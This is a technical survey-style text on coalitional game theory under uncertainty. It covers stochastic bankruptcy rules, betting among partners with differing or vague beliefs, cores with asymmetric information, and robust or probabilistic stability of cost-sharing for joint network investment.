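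Constrained equal losses needs a different deviation, because the first widow never gets anything and so has nothing to trade. In Habis and Herings's deviation, the second widow gives the third 1 when the estate is 200 and gets 1.13 back when it is 300. The third widow also gives the first 0.01 when the estate is 300, so all three gain.

In each of these examples, the three widows together replace the rule with a contract they all prefer, and no widow threatens to leave. Their gains are small. In every deviation that Habis and Herings give, each widow's gain is worth less to her than a sure extra 1, although the estate averages 200. A modest negotiating cost could therefore be enough to keep the old rule in place.

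The proportional rule was always stable when the players had to divide the estate in fixed fractions. It fails here because the widows can move money between states, which fixed fractions did not allow.

### Why equal awards survive

Habis and Herings prove that constrained equal awards is in the weak sequential core if everyone agrees on the probabilities and has the same strictly concave utility function. Strict concavity means that an extra unit of money is worth less the more a person has. The later version, *Stochastic bankruptcy games*, assumes a differentiable, concave function instead of a strictly concave one.

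The paper's proof uses Lagrange multipliers, but there is a shorter argument. Moving money from someone who has more to someone who has less never lowers the total of a concave function. Constrained equal awards makes payments as equal as the claims allow, so it maximises total utility in each state. Because the players agree on the probabilities, the rule also maximises total expected utility among all contracts that pay nobody more than her claim. Any deviation by the whole group that made everyone better off would raise this total, so no credible one exists.

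A smaller coalition S faces its own bankruptcy problem, with estate v_ω(S) in state ω. By the same argument, its members maximize their total utility if they divide that estate by constrained equal awards. But v_ω(S) never exceeds what they already receive under the original contract, so this division gives none of them more than she has now.

The cap on payments can leave some risk badly shared. Suppose the estate is 300 or 600 with equal probability. Constrained equal awards pays each widow 100 in the first case and the full claims of 100, 200 and 300 in the second. The first and third widows could both gain if the first gave up 10 when the estate is 300 and received 15 when it is 600. But the other two would refuse to pay the first widow 115, which is more than her claim, because they could give her 100 and keep 500 instead of 485. If the contract were binding, all three could agree to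 this trade, with a small payment to the second widow, so constrained equal awards would no longer be stable.

The condition that everyone has the same utility function also matters. In the original example, equal awards pays each widow 33.3, 66.7 or 100. Suppose the third widow is risk-neutral and the other two are as before. The third could give the first 10 when the estate is 100 in exchange for 11 when it is 300. The first would gain, and the third would profit on average and could share that profit with the second, so the three would replace the rule. Creditors with very different wealth may also value an extra payment differently, even if they have the same general attitude to risk. If everyone is risk-neutral and agrees on the probabilities, all the rules in the table are stable.

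*Stochastic bankruptcy games* recommends constrained equal awards to anyone who wants a well-founded rule that needs no enforcement. But widows who prefer proportional division do not have to switch to equal payments. Of all the contracts that stay within the claims in every state and give each widow at least as much expected utility as the proportional rule, the one with the highest total utility is stable in this example. The three widows together cannot improve on it, and any smaller group would have far too little money to do so.

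Another simple method that works, besides constrained equal awards, is to pay claims in full in a fixed order of priority until the estate runs out, as when secured creditors rank ahead of unsecured ones. This is the same as paying by order of arrival with the order reversed, because the last creditor to arrive adds the smaller of his claim and the estate. The order is the same in every state, so the proof for games that are convex in every state applies, and the contract is in the weak sequential core whatever the creditors' attitudes to risk or beliefs about the probabilities.

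## Partners with different beliefs or information

Many of the tests so far assume that all members assign the same probabilities. If members are also risk-neutral, stability depends only on the expected game. When members disagree about the probabilities, there is no single expected game, and a contract can make every member expect to gain even though it produces nothing.

### Betting on the state

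Two risk-neutral partners earn 10 together in either of two states and nothing alone. Partner 1 gives the first state a probability of 0.6, and partner 2 gives it 0.4. If partner 2 pays partner 1 a sum t in the first state and receives t in the second, each expects to gain 0.6t − 0.4t = 0.2t. They can add such a bet to any contract, and a larger bet is always better for both, so the core is empty.

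Now suppose no payment can be negative. The largest bet then gives all 10 to partner 1 in the first state and all 10 to partner 2 in the second. Each partner values this contract at 6, for a total of 12, although they only ever have 10. Stable contracts exist again, and they are the ones that pay out the full 10 and give partner 1 everything in the first state, or partner 2 everything in the second, or both. Under any other contract, the partners could still raise the bet a little.

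The partners can no longer transfer value one for one. To raise partner 1's value from 6 to 7, the contract has to pay him 2.5 in the second state, which lowers partner 2's expected payment by 1.5. One therefore has to return to the definition of blocking, but the averaging argument for binding contracts still works, because an expected payment is linear whatever the probabilities. If neither payments nor worths can be negative, a stable contract exists whenever the game in every state has a nonempty core, however much the members disagree.

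The floor need not be imposed separately if partners can leave once they know the state, just as the freedom to leave limited the bets of players who like risk. Risk aversion also limits the bets. If both partners have exponential utility with a risk tolerance of 10, the optimal bet is about 2.0 and raises each partner's certainty equivalent by 0.2. Beyond that size, the extra risk outweighs the extra expected gain.

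Whatever the true probability is, one partner's true expected gain from the bet is the other's loss, so at least one of them is wrong about the odds. This does not make the contract less stable, because partners decide whether to leave based on what they believe. But if they disagree only because they have seen different data, the agreement may break down when they share that data. Partners may see different data in the model in *Probably approximately correct stability of allocations in uncertain coalitional games* (Pantazis, Fele and colleagues, 2024).

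### Beliefs vaguer than probabilities

*Bel Coalitional Games* (Grabisch and Lorenzini, 2024) introduced a model for partners who are unwilling to name a single probability. Each partner spreads a total mass of 1 over sets of states instead of single states. His belief in an event A, written ν(A), is the mass on sets that lie entirely inside A. The plausibility of A, written ν̄(A), is the mass on sets that overlap A, so ν̄(A) = 1 − ν(not A).

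The trio earns 60 in the low state and 140 in the high state, while each pair earns a sure 60. Suppose a member puts mass 0.4 on the low state, 0.4 on the high state and 0.2 on the set of both. His belief in the high state is then 0.4 and its plausibility is 0.6, so in effect he thinks its probability lies between those values.

Members value a random payment X by its Choquet integral. If x_1 ≤ x_2 ≤ … ≤ x_d are the payments in increasing order, then

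C_ν(X) = x_1 + Σ (x_k − x_{k−1}) · ν(X ≥ x_k),

where the sum runs from k = 2 to d. The member counts the smallest payment in full and weights each further step by his belief that the payment will reach it. A contract that pays 10 in the low state and 70 in the high state is worth 10 + 0.4 · 60 = 34 to him. With plausibility in place of belief, the result is 10 + 0.6 · 60 = 46. For belief functions, these are the lowest and highest expected values that any probability compatible with his beliefs would give. If ν is an ordinary probability, both equal the expected value.

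In their survey, Grabisch and Lorenzini write that belief functions induce a risk-loving attitude and plausibility functions a risk-averse one. For payoffs, it is the other way round. The member above also values the reverse contract, 70 in the low state and 10 in the high state, at 34. Half of each contract together gives him a sure 40, which he prefers to either. A taste for such hedges is what David Schmeidler called uncertainty aversion in 1989, and he showed that it corresponds to convex capacities, a class that includes belief functions. The survey itself gives the property responsible for it:

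C_ν(X + Y) ≥ C_ν(X) + C_ν(Y).

The contracts in Bel coalitional games pay the members, so the members are cautious. The survey's labels would be right if X were a cost. Someone who ranked costs by C_ν would treat an uncertain bill of 10 or 70 as if it were 34, and would therefore prefer it to a sure bill of 40.

### When vague beliefs overlap

Let each member j have his own belief function ν_j, and let c(S) be the random total that a contract pays to coalition S. Grabisch and Lorenzini prove that if the contract is in the core, every coalition S has at least one member j for whom

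C_{ν_j}(v_ω(S)) ≤ C_{ν̄_j}(c(S)).

This means that at least one member's low estimate of what S could earn must not exceed his high estimate of what S receives. If every member's low estimate exceeded his high estimate, S could leave, pay its members what they received before and share the difference D = v_ω(S) − c(S) equally. By the inequality above, member j values D at no less than C_{ν_j}(v_ω(S)) − C_{ν̄_j}(c(S)), which is positive. Adding a share of D to his old payment therefore makes him better off, so S would block.

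The condition is not sufficient. In the betting example, an equal split meets it, yet no contract is stable without a floor on payments.

Vaguer beliefs can stop the betting. Suppose partner 1 thinks the probability of the first state is between 0.45 and 0.75, and partner 2 thinks it is between 0.25 and 0.55. The midpoints are still 0.6 and 0.4, but partner 1 now values a bet of t on the first state at 0.45t − 0.55t = −0.1t, and partner 2 values the other side at −0.1t too. Neither wants the opposite bet either. The stable contracts are exactly the sure splits of the 10 that give neither partner a negative amount. If the ranges were 0.55 to 0.65 and 0.35 to 0.45, each partner would value the bet at 0.1t, and the core would be empty again.

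With any number of members and states, unlimited bets are possible exactly when no probability distribution is compatible with everyone's beliefs. If a compatible distribution exists and the game in every state has a nonempty core, there is a stable contract. This follows from the averaging argument for cautious members, because the Choquet integral is concave and adding a sure payment raises it by the amount of that payment.

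### A shared vague belief

If all members have the same belief function ν, a contract c is in the core whenever

Σ C_ν(c_j) ≥ C_ν(v_ω(S)) for every coalition S,

where the sum runs over the members of S. A coalition that leaves cannot give its members values that add up to more than C_ν(v_ω(S)), because splitting a payment never raises its total value. Grabisch and Lorenzini (2026), in *Properties of the core and other solution concepts of Bel coalitional games*, state that the condition is also necessary if ν is a probability. In fact it is necessary for every shared belief function. If the members of S get less than C_ν(v_ω(S)) in total, one of them can carry all the risk and pay the others sure sums, just as among risk-neutral members, so that all of them gain.

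The trio's shared belief in the high state must therefore be at least 3/8, the same threshold as for a known probability. If the belief is 0.4, the trio's worth is evaluated at 60 + 80 · 0.4 = 92. If the members instead think only that the probability is between 0.3 and 0.7, the worth is evaluated at 60 + 80 · 0.3 = 84 and no contract is stable, although a known probability of 0.5 would be more than enough. Vagueness makes the grand coalition less stable here because its extra earnings are uncertain, while the pairs' earnings are sure.

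Vagueness also rules out some contracts that risk-neutral members would accept. One of the trio's earlier contracts paid the players 10, 20 and 30 in the low state and 70, 50 and 20 in the high state. With a belief of 0.4 in each state, the players value their payments at 34, 32 and 24. The sum is 90, which is 2 less than the possible 92, because player 3's payment falls when the others' rise. All three would gain from a contract under which nobody receives less when the total is larger.

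The survey extends convexity to these games by requiring, for all coalitions S and T, that

C_ν̄(v_ω(S)) + C_ν̄(v_ω(T)) ≤ C_ν(v_ω(S ∪ T)) + C_ν(v_ω(S ∩ T)).

Payment by order of arrival in each state is then stable. But the condition is extremely strict, because taking S = T shows that the high and low estimates of every coalition's worth must coincide. In the two-state example, every coalition would need to have the same worth in both states. A stable contract exists whenever the game in every state has a nonempty core, because some probability distribution is always compatible with a shared belief.

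Grabisch and Lorenzini apply their model to market games in *Bel coalitional games with application to market games* (2025). In a market game, each player owns some goods and has a concave production function, and a coalition earns the most it can produce by redistributing its members' goods among them. Such a game always has a nonempty core.

For example, farmer 1 has 16 units of water in the first state and none in the second, and farmer 2 has the reverse. A farm with w units of water produces √w tonnes of grain. Alone, each farmer harvests 4 tonnes or nothing. Together they use 8 units each and harvest a total of about 5.7 tonnes in either state. If both believe that each state has a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, a farmer values working alone at 1.6 tonnes, so any sure split that gives each at least that much is stable.

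### What a partner's consent reveals

In Bel coalitional games, all members learn about the state at the same time, whereas Ieong and Shoham let members learn different things. Each player has an information partition, which groups together the states he cannot tell apart. Players start with the same probabilities and know each other's partitions, but not which group another player has observed. A coalition may block before anyone learns anything, after players receive their private information, or once the state is public. The second stage is the difficult one because a partner's willingness to sign then conveys information too.

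Lee and Volij (1997), in *The Core of Economies with Asymmetric Information*, illustrate this with two people who may swap envelopes. There are four equally likely states, and each person sees only his own envelope:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1's envelope | 1 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Player 2's envelope | 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 |

In state 3, player 1 has 4 and thinks the other envelope contains 2 or 8, for an average of 5. Player 2 has 8 and thinks the other contains 4 or 16, for an average of 10. Both seem to gain from a swap. But player 1 would never give up 16 for 8, so if he is willing to swap, he must have 4, and player 2 should refuse.

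Ieong and Shoham build this reasoning into their definition of blocking. Members ignore every state in which some partner would refuse the new contract, then check whether anybody would now refuse in the states that remain, and so on. In their example, player 1 is risk-neutral and player 2 is cautious. Player 1 cannot tell state 1 from state 2, or state 3 from state 4. Player 2 cannot tell state 2 from state 3. Somebody proposes replacing the old contract with a new one:

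| State | Probability | Old payments | New payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 3, 3 | 6, 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 9, 3 | 7.5, 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1, 3 | 1.5, 2.5 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 3, 3 | 2.8, 3.2 |

Both players recognise a fifth state, in which the payments stay the same. Suppose state 4 has occurred. Player 2 knows this and would gain 0.2. Player 1 expects 2.28 instead of 2.2, so he seems to gain too. But player 2 would refuse in state 1, where he gets nothing. Player 1's agreement would then take effect only in state 2, where he loses, so he refuses there. Player 2's agreement would then take effect only in state 3, where he loses, so he refuses as well. Player 1 can now infer that any agreement would take effect only in state 4, where he would get 2.8 instead of 3, so the proposal fails.

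For risk-neutral members, Ieong and Shoham show that a coalition can block at this middle stage exactly when its expected worth exceeds its expected payments in some event that its members could identify by pooling their information. The members do not need to talk, because they can write a contract that pays well in that event and terribly in any event that some member can distinguish from it. They will all sign only if the event has occurred.

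The trio shows how much this matters. Suppose the low and high states are equally likely and the members are risk-neutral:

| Who learns the state before leaving is possible | Stable contracts |
|---|---|
| Nobody | each player averages between 20 and 40 |
| Player 1 only | player 1 averages between 30 and 40 |
| Two or three players | none |

If only player 1 knows the state, any pair that includes him can recognise the low state and must then receive at least 60. The trio has only 60 in that state, so players 2 and 3 each get nothing or pay something. Players 2 and 3 must still receive at least 60 together on average, since they could leave without knowing the state. The payments (60, 0, 0) in the low state and (20, 60, 60) in the high state meet all the conditions. If a second player also knows the state, every pair includes someone who does, and the trio's 60 is not enough to give all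 three pairs 60 each, so player 1's knowledge no longer protects him.

The stability conditions for a larger event are averages of the conditions for its single states. If members are risk-neutral, a contract that is stable once the state is public is therefore also stable at the middle stage, and one that is stable at the middle stage is also stable at the start. This can fail when members are risk-averse, as with the two players who preferred half each to a stable winner-takes-all contract.

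### How much members may tell each other

Thirty years earlier, Wilson (1978), in *Information, Efficiency, and the Core of an Economy*, had shown that for cautious members the existence of a core can depend on what they tell each other. In one of his examples, three players own different amounts of a single good in three equally likely states:

| Player | Owns in a, b, c | Recognises | Insurance contract in a, b, c |
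|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 1, 3 | a | 5, 2, 2 |
| 2 | 3, 5, 1 | b | 2, 5, 2 |
| 3 | 1, 3, 5 | c | 2, 2, 5 |

In each state, one player knows what has happened and keeps his 5. The other two each think they own 1 or 3 with equal probability, so they prefer a sure 2.

Wilson's coarse core allows a coalition to object only in an event that all its members can recognise without talking. Each member must also expect to gain, given what he knows. The only event that players 1 and 2 both recognise is that one of the three states has occurred, so they would need a contract that works in all three. In state a, player 1 would want more than 5 of their 8, leaving player 2 less than 3. Player 2 cannot tell a from c and wants to average more than 2, so he needs more than 1 in state c. In state b, player 2 would want more than 5 of their 6, leaving player 1 less than 1. By the same reasoning, player 1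 then needs more than 3 in state c. Together they need more than 4 in state c, but they own only 4. The same argument applies to the other pairs, and the insurance contract is in the coarse core.

The fine core also allows members to pool what they know. In state a, player 1 can tell player 2 the state, so player 2 knows that he owns 3 and no longer accepts 2. Any pair can identify the state by pooling information, so each pair must receive at least what it owns, and the informed player must receive at least 5. The only division of the 9 units that meets these conditions gives each player what he already owns.

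But if the players don't share information, all three prefer a contract that gives 5.2 to the player who recognises the state and 1.9 to each of the others. With logarithmic utility, for example, an even chance of 1 or 3 is worth only about 1.73, less than a certain 1.9. The fine core is therefore empty. Small coalitions use information to opt out of insurance, while the whole group can still insure those who know little. Risk-neutral players would not want insurance, so keeping what they own would be stable.

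The coarse core, by contrast, is nonempty under the usual assumptions of concave utility. Wilson's proof treats a player who has observed *a* and the same player who has not as two different persons. These persons may form coalitions only for events that all members recognise. The resulting game satisfies Scarf's condition for a nonempty core, and a point in that core gives a contract in the coarse core.

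Coalition members who cannot communicate may also miss obvious gains. In an example based on one of Lee and Volij's, player 2 knows the state and player 1 does not. In one state, the two earn 5 together and nothing alone. In the others, they earn 1 together, which player 2 could also earn alone. A contract that gives player 1 nothing and player 2 only what he could earn alone wastes 5 in the first state, yet it is in the coarse core because player 2 cannot gain in the other states.

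Lee and Volij therefore also allow offers that the other side cannot sensibly refuse. In the first state, player 2 can offer player 1 a payment of 2.5 in that state and 1 in any other. Player 1 gains in every state, so he should accept whatever he infers from the offer. Their coarse+ core excludes the wasteful contract and is always contained in the coarse core.

### When nobody can check the reports

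Wilson's contracts assume that the state becomes verifiable by the time the members pay. Suppose that two cautious partners each earn 10 or nothing, see only their own earnings and agree to share the total equally. A partner who earned 10 does better to report earning nothing. If the other reports 10, he receives 5 instead of nothing, and if the other reports nothing, he avoids paying 5. The contract has to make honesty worthwhile, which reduces what the whole group and every smaller coalition can achieve.

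*Cooperative Games with Incomplete Information* (Forges and Serrano, 2011) reports that Rajiv Vohra showed in 1999 that even the coarse core can be empty when members must have an incentive to report their information honestly. If members sign before learning anything and value money linearly, side payments can provide that incentive. Forges, Mertens and Vohra found in *The Ex Ante Incentive Compatible Core in the Absence of Wealth Effects* (2002) that the core is then nonempty in almost all cases. But they constructed a well-behaved exchange economy in which it is empty, even when members can allocate goods by lottery.

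Later models do not fix in advance how much a coalition may communicate. Forges and Serrano describe one in which a mediator privately collects reports and proposes a new contract, which takes effect only if everyone involved accepts it. Members learn exactly what acceptance reveals in equilibrium. Stable contracts exist here under further assumptions, for instance if utility is linear in money and some contract that induces honest reporting would be stable even after the state became public.

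## A joint investment with uncertain revenue: stability in every scenario or with a stated probability

Partners who do not trust any estimate of the odds can look for a split of the payoff that no coalition would want to leave in any scenario. If no such split exists, they can estimate how likely a given split is to be stable. *Co-Investment under Revenue Uncertainty Based on Stochastic Coalitional Game Theory* (Sakr, Araldo and colleagues, 2025) applies both standards to companies that share the cost of new network infrastructure.

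The infrastructure is for mobile edge computing, which puts servers close to users, for example at base stations, so that services such as augmented reality respond faster. Only the network operator can install the servers, but the service providers collect the revenue, so the operator is reluctant to pay for them alone. Under the proposed scheme, the operator and the providers buy the servers together, shift capacity between providers from hour to hour, and divide the proceeds after about five years.

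Each coalition chooses its capacity and hourly allocation in advance to maximise its expected profit. Its worth v_ω(S) in scenario ω is its providers' revenue minus the cost of the capacity it bought. A coalition without the operator cannot install anything and earns 0. The operator alone also earns 0 because it has no customers of its own.

The expected game always has a nonempty core. A larger coalition can copy the plan of a smaller one inside it and give the newcomers no capacity, so expected worth never falls as a coalition grows. If the operator receives the whole expected profit V(N), every coalition S that includes the operator gets at least V(S), and every other coalition gets 0, which is what it could earn alone. Sakr and colleagues use this split only to prove that the core is nonempty. But stability in expectation does not guarantee stability in every scenario, such as one in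 which the group has bought servers for a provider whose customers never come.

### A boom and a slump

Suppose three players earn nothing alone, and a boom and a slump are equally likely:

| | Boom | Slump | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three players | 12 | 6 | 9 |
| Each pair | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Least the trio must earn for a core | 9 | 7.5 | 8.25 |

If each player takes a third of the total, a pair receives 8 in the boom and 4 in the slump. The pair's average of 6 is more than the 5.5 it could expect alone, so risk-neutral players who must keep to the contract will sign it. In the slump, however, every division of the total of 6 leaves some pair with at most 4, and that pair could have earned 5 alone.

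Stability in every state implies stability in expectation, because a coalition that receives at least v_ω(S) in every state receives at least V(S) on average. The table shows that the converse fails. In this example, the risk-neutral players have a stable contract as long as the boom has a probability of at least 1/3, but no contract is stable in every state if the slump has any positive probability.

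### The same fractions in every scenario

The standard that Sakr and colleagues adopt comes from Doan and Nguyen and is stricter still, because the players must also use the same fractions of the total in every scenario. A list of fractions y that add up to 1 is in the robust core if

y(S) · v_ω(N) ≥ v_ω(S) for every coalition S and every scenario ω.

The total v_ω(N) has to be positive in every scenario. Dividing by it turns the conditions into

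y(S) ≥ max over ω of v_ω(S)/v_ω(N).

The robust core is therefore the core of an ordinary game in which the grand coalition is worth 1 and each smaller coalition is worth the largest fraction of the total it could earn in any scenario. In the example, a pair could earn half the total in the boom and five sixths in the slump, so it is worth five sixths. A symmetric three-player game like this one has a nonempty core only if each pair is worth at most two thirds, so the robust core is empty.

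It can be empty even when the core is nonempty in every scenario. This happens with the two players who could each earn the whole 1 alone in one of two states, because fixed fractions would have to give each of them the entire total.

One advantage of the fixed fractions is that nobody will leave a split in the robust core, whatever their attitude to risk, if a departing coalition must also divide its worth in fixed fractions. The argument for proportional division of the estate still applies, because it used only the fact that S receives at least v_ω(S) in every state. Members who can write more flexible contracts might still leave to insure one another.

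### How much uncertainty a split can survive

In an example from Doan and Nguyen, each of three players would normally earn 1 alone, the pairs {1,2} and {1,3} would earn 2, {2,3} would earn 3, and all three together would earn 5. Each player then adds a random amount between −Δ and Δ to the worth of any coalition he joins. How large can Δ be before the robust core is empty?

The answer depends on the stability value σ, the largest amount by which the worth of every smaller coalition could rise without emptying the core of the original game. Player 1 and the pair {2,3} can earn 4 separately, 1 less than the total, so each of the two worths can rise by 1/2. No other combination of coalitions is more restrictive, so σ = 1/2. Doan and Nguyen prove that, for n players and nonnegative worths v(S), the robust core is nonempty whenever Δ is less than both v(N)/n and

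σ / max over S of [|S|(1 − y_S) + (n − |S|)y_S], where y_S = (v(S) + σ)/v(N).

Here the first limit is 5/3 and the second is 1/3, so any Δ below 1/3 is safe. The exact limit is 5/13, or about 0.385. Player 1's claim is strongest when he has good luck and the others have bad luck, since he could then earn 1 + Δ alone out of a total of 5 − Δ. In the opposite case, players 2 and 3 could earn 3 + 2Δ out of 5 + Δ. At Δ = 5/13 these fractions are 0.3 and 0.7, which add up to exactly 1, so the total is just enough to meet both claims. In 10,000 randomly generated three-player games, Doan and Nguyen found that the limit from their theorem was usually not far below the exact limit.

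A scenario can also be a possible probability distribution instead of an outcome. For example, retailers may know the distribution of demand at each shop but not the joint distribution. Doan and Nguyen show that if these retailers maximise their worst-case expected profit, a coalition should order exactly what its members would have ordered separately.

Suppose that three shops buy a good at 1 per unit and sell it at 2, and each has a demand of 10, 20 or 30 with equal probability. Each orders 20 units. If the demands at shops 1 and 2 always add up to 40, and shop 3's demand always equals shop 1's, shops 1 and 2 expect a joint profit of 40, while all three expect 53.3. Shops 1 and 2 would therefore need three quarters of the total to stay in the grand coalition. Under other joint distributions, each of the other two pairs would need the same share, so no fixed fractions can satisfy all three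 pairs. However, a stable division exists for each joint distribution if the shops know which one applies.

The problem disappears when the buying price is close enough to zero or to the selling price. The shops then order enough for the highest possible demand or only enough for the lowest, so the correlation between demands does not affect their expected profit. Doan and Nguyen prove that the robust core is nonempty in both cases.

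### The probability that the coalition is stable

Sakr and colleagues argue that requiring stability in every scenario would rule out almost any investment. They call the grand coalition stable with probability at least ν if there is a set of scenarios, with probability at least ν, in which the total is always positive and the same list of fractions always satisfies every coalition. In the boom-and-slump example, equal fractions work in the boom but no fractions work in the slump, so the highest possible ν is 1/2.

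For the servers, this probability has a simple exact form because the operator is indispensable. If a coalition S that includes the operator would have earned more than v_ω(N), its members would need more than the total, leaving the remaining providers with a negative fraction. They would refuse this because they can earn 0 alone. If no coalition would have earned more, giving the operator everything satisfies all the conditions. The highest possible ν is therefore the probability that the grand coalition makes a profit and no smaller coalition would have made a larger one.

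A split that gives the providers something may be stable less often. Suppose there are two providers and three scenarios with the following profits:

| Coalition | Probability 0.6 | Probability 0.3 | Probability 0.1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator and provider 1 | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Operator and provider 2 | 30 | 10 | −10 | 20 |
| All three | 100 | 80 | 60 | 90 |

The operator and provider 1 would do better without provider 2 only in the last scenario, so the grand coalition is stable with probability 0.9. But to stay in the coalition in both of the other scenarios, they need 80 per cent of the total, which leaves provider 2 with at most 20 per cent. If provider 2 insists on 36 per cent, the split is stable with probability at most 0.6.

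If provider 2 received 36 per cent, the operator and provider 1 would average 57.6 together, although they could expect 64 without provider 2. Risk-neutral partners would therefore reject this split, even though it is stable more often than not. They would give provider 2 at most 26/90 of the total, or about 29 per cent. The probability of stability depends on how often a coalition would lose by staying, but not on how much it would lose.

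### A lower bound for the servers

Sakr and colleagues calculate a lower bound on the probability of stability that needs only the variance or the range of each provider's revenue. They take a threshold δ from Doan and Nguyen's theorem, with σ replaced by the smallest surplus that any coalition has under a chosen core split of the expected game. The grand coalition should then be stable whenever every provider's total revenue is within δ of its expected value. If providers' revenues are independent and s_i is the standard deviation of provider i's revenue, Chebyshev's inequality gives

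ν ≥ Π (1 − s_i²/δ²),

where any negative factor counts as zero. If revenue is also bounded and independent from hour to hour, Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound that approaches 1 much faster as δ grows. Its factors are 1 − 2exp(−2δ²/Σ_t R_it²), where R_it is the range of provider i's revenue in hour t.

The proof has a gap because Doan and Nguyen's theorem assumes that a player's random deviation adds the same amount to every coalition he joins. Here a provider may receive capacity only during the day in the grand coalition but around the clock in a smaller one, so a surge in evening demand would raise the smaller coalition's revenue but not the grand coalition's. A correct proof would have to limit the deviations in every coalition the provider could join, with a somewhat lower threshold.

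In the simulations, providers 1, 2 and 3 have similar traffic, provider 4 has more and provider 5 has less. In the first set of simulations, each hour's demand can vary independently by up to a given percentage of its expected value. Without provider 5, the bound is 1 even when demand can vary by 100 per cent. With providers 1, 2, 3 and 5, it falls to zero once demand can vary by about 50 per cent. With all five, it is already zero at 25 per cent.

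A small provider has this effect because the threshold depends on how much the least valuable member adds. Let σ be the smallest surplus of any coalition. Provider 5 would earn nothing alone, so it must receive at least σ, and the rest of the group must receive at least σ more than it could earn without provider 5. These two surpluses add up to the amount provider 5 contributes, so σ is at most half of that amount. The resulting threshold is the same amount of money for every provider, and a large provider's revenue easily varies by more than that. At 25 per cent, the factor is 1 for provider 5 and 0 for provider 4.

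A lower bound of zero is compatible with any probability of stability, so these results do not show that a mix of large and small providers makes the coalition unstable, as Sakr and colleagues conclude. Nor do they show that provider 4 is risk-averse, since the providers in the model maximise expected profit. Independent hourly fluctuations largely cancel out over 43,800 hours. If hourly demand were uniform between zero and twice a constant mean, the standard deviation of a provider's five-year revenue would be only about 0.3 per cent of its expected value. With five providers, one could instead simulate the profits of the grand coalition and the 31 smaller coalitions that include the operator, and count how often the members of a smaller coalition would do better on their own.

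### Profit as a weaker standard

In the second set of simulations, demand depends strongly on its own past, so a service may take off or never find users. Chebyshev's inequality is then too weak to say anything useful about stability. Sakr and colleagues therefore turn to the probability that the investment makes a profit. If the expected profit is m and total revenue has variance s², this probability is at least

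m²/(m² + s²).

With one operator and two providers over five years, they found:

| Weight of the random part of demand | Lower bound | Share of 100 simulations with a profit for all |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

The group divides the money at the end according to the nucleolus of the realised game. In the last row, the operator never lost money, but one provider made a profit in only 79 per cent of the simulations and the other in only 69 per cent.

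Profit is necessary for stability here, since anyone can earn 0 by staying out, but it is not sufficient. In the slump, the three players can each make a profit of 2, but a pair would then receive only 4 in total, when it could earn 5 on its own.

Sakr and colleagues also find that investment is safer when demand is more persistent, as measured by the Hurst parameter H of the random process. But a higher H also raises expected demand, which grows in proportion to t^H in their model. If t counts hours, expected demand after five years is about 70 times as high at H = 0.7 as at H = 0.3. Much of the apparent benefit of persistence may therefore come from higher expected demand.

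### Between the average and the worst case

Partners can also give bad scenarios extra weight without insisting on stability in each one. Kóczy (2019), in *The risk-based core for cooperative games with uncertainty*, mentions a 2005 model by Bossert, Derks and Peters in which the players do not know which of two ordinary games they will play. Suppose these players compare contracts by their worst payment. A coalition S can then secure its members a total of min_ω v_ω(S), because extra money in better states does not raise their worst payments. Adding a sure sum to a player's payment raises the worst payment by the same amount, so the theorem on certainty equivalents applies, and a stable contract exists exactly when the game with these lowest worths has a nonempty core.

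The boom-and-slump game fails this test, since the lowest worths are 6 for the trio and 5 for a pair. But the worst-case comparison can be less strict than the average. If the trio earned 12 in the boom and 8 in the slump, and each pair earned 10 and 5, the lowest worths would be 8 and 5, and a core would exist. With the average worths, 10 for the trio and 7.5 for each pair, there would be no core. Players who care only about the slump ignore the boom, when forming a pair is most tempting.

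Kóczy's own model covers the range between these standards. Each coalition values leaving at a weighted average of the quantiles of its worth, and cautious players put more weight on low quantiles. A split is in the risk-based core if every coalition receives at least this value.

In Kóczy's example, three people assemble a wardrobe. Together they always earn 3, and alone they earn nothing. A pair earns 3 with probability 0.9, 1 with probability 0.05 and nothing otherwise. If the players value a pair at its average earnings of 2.75, no split is stable, so the core is empty. If they use the average of the worst quarter of outcomes, a pair is worth 2, and the only stable split is 1 each. If they use the average of the worst tenth, a pair is worth 0.5, and there are many stable splits. Kóczy proves that the core never shrinks when the players shift weight towards worse outcomes.

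This result depends on the fact that only leaving is risky. In the boom-and-slump game, staying is risky too. If all three players give the slump a weight of w, the trio is worth 12 − 6w and a pair 6 − w, so a stable contract requires

12 − 6w ≥ 1.5(6 − w), or w ≤ 2/3.

Risk-neutral players use w = 1/2 and pass. Players who judge by the average of the worst three quarters of outcomes use w = 2/3 and only just pass, and anyone more cautious fails. As with vague beliefs, caution makes the trio less stable because most of its advantage over the pairs comes in the boom.

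Kóczy applies the same idea to coalitions whose earnings after leaving depend on how the other players regroup. Each possible regrouping is then a state. If coalitions always expect the least favourable regrouping, they leave only when they would gain under every regrouping, so the core is at its largest.

### When the partners have only samples

Risk-neutral partners need only the average worths, but they may have to estimate them from a few past observations. Coalitions may then appear satisfied only because the sample underestimates what they could earn. *Distributionally robust stability of payoff allocations in stochastic coalitional games* (Pantazis, Franci and colleagues, 2023) protects against this by considering every distribution within a Wasserstein distance ε of the observed one. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one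 distribution into the other.

A split is in their distributionally robust core if each coalition receives at least the highest average worth that any of these distributions gives it. Suppose a trio always earns 9, while each pair earns 5 or 6 with equal probability, but nobody knows this probability. If the sample average for every pair is 5.6 and ε = 0.3, the highest average is 5.9. Each pair must then receive at least 5.9, so each player gets between 2.8 and 3.1. Under the true average of 5.5, any split that gives each player between 2 and 3.5 is stable, which includes every split in the smaller estimated core.

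Pantazis and colleagues prove that if coalition S has K independent samples and ε ≤ 1, the true distribution lies outside its range with probability at most

β_S = C · exp(−qKε^max(p,2)),

where p is the number of uncertain quantities, and C and q depend on p and on how quickly the tails of the distribution shrink. The formula excludes p = 2. If coalitions collect their samples separately, the whole robust core lies inside the true expected core with probability at least Π(1 − β_S). With more data and a suitably shrinking ε, it converges to the expected core, provided that small changes in the uncertain quantities cause only proportionally small changes in the worths.

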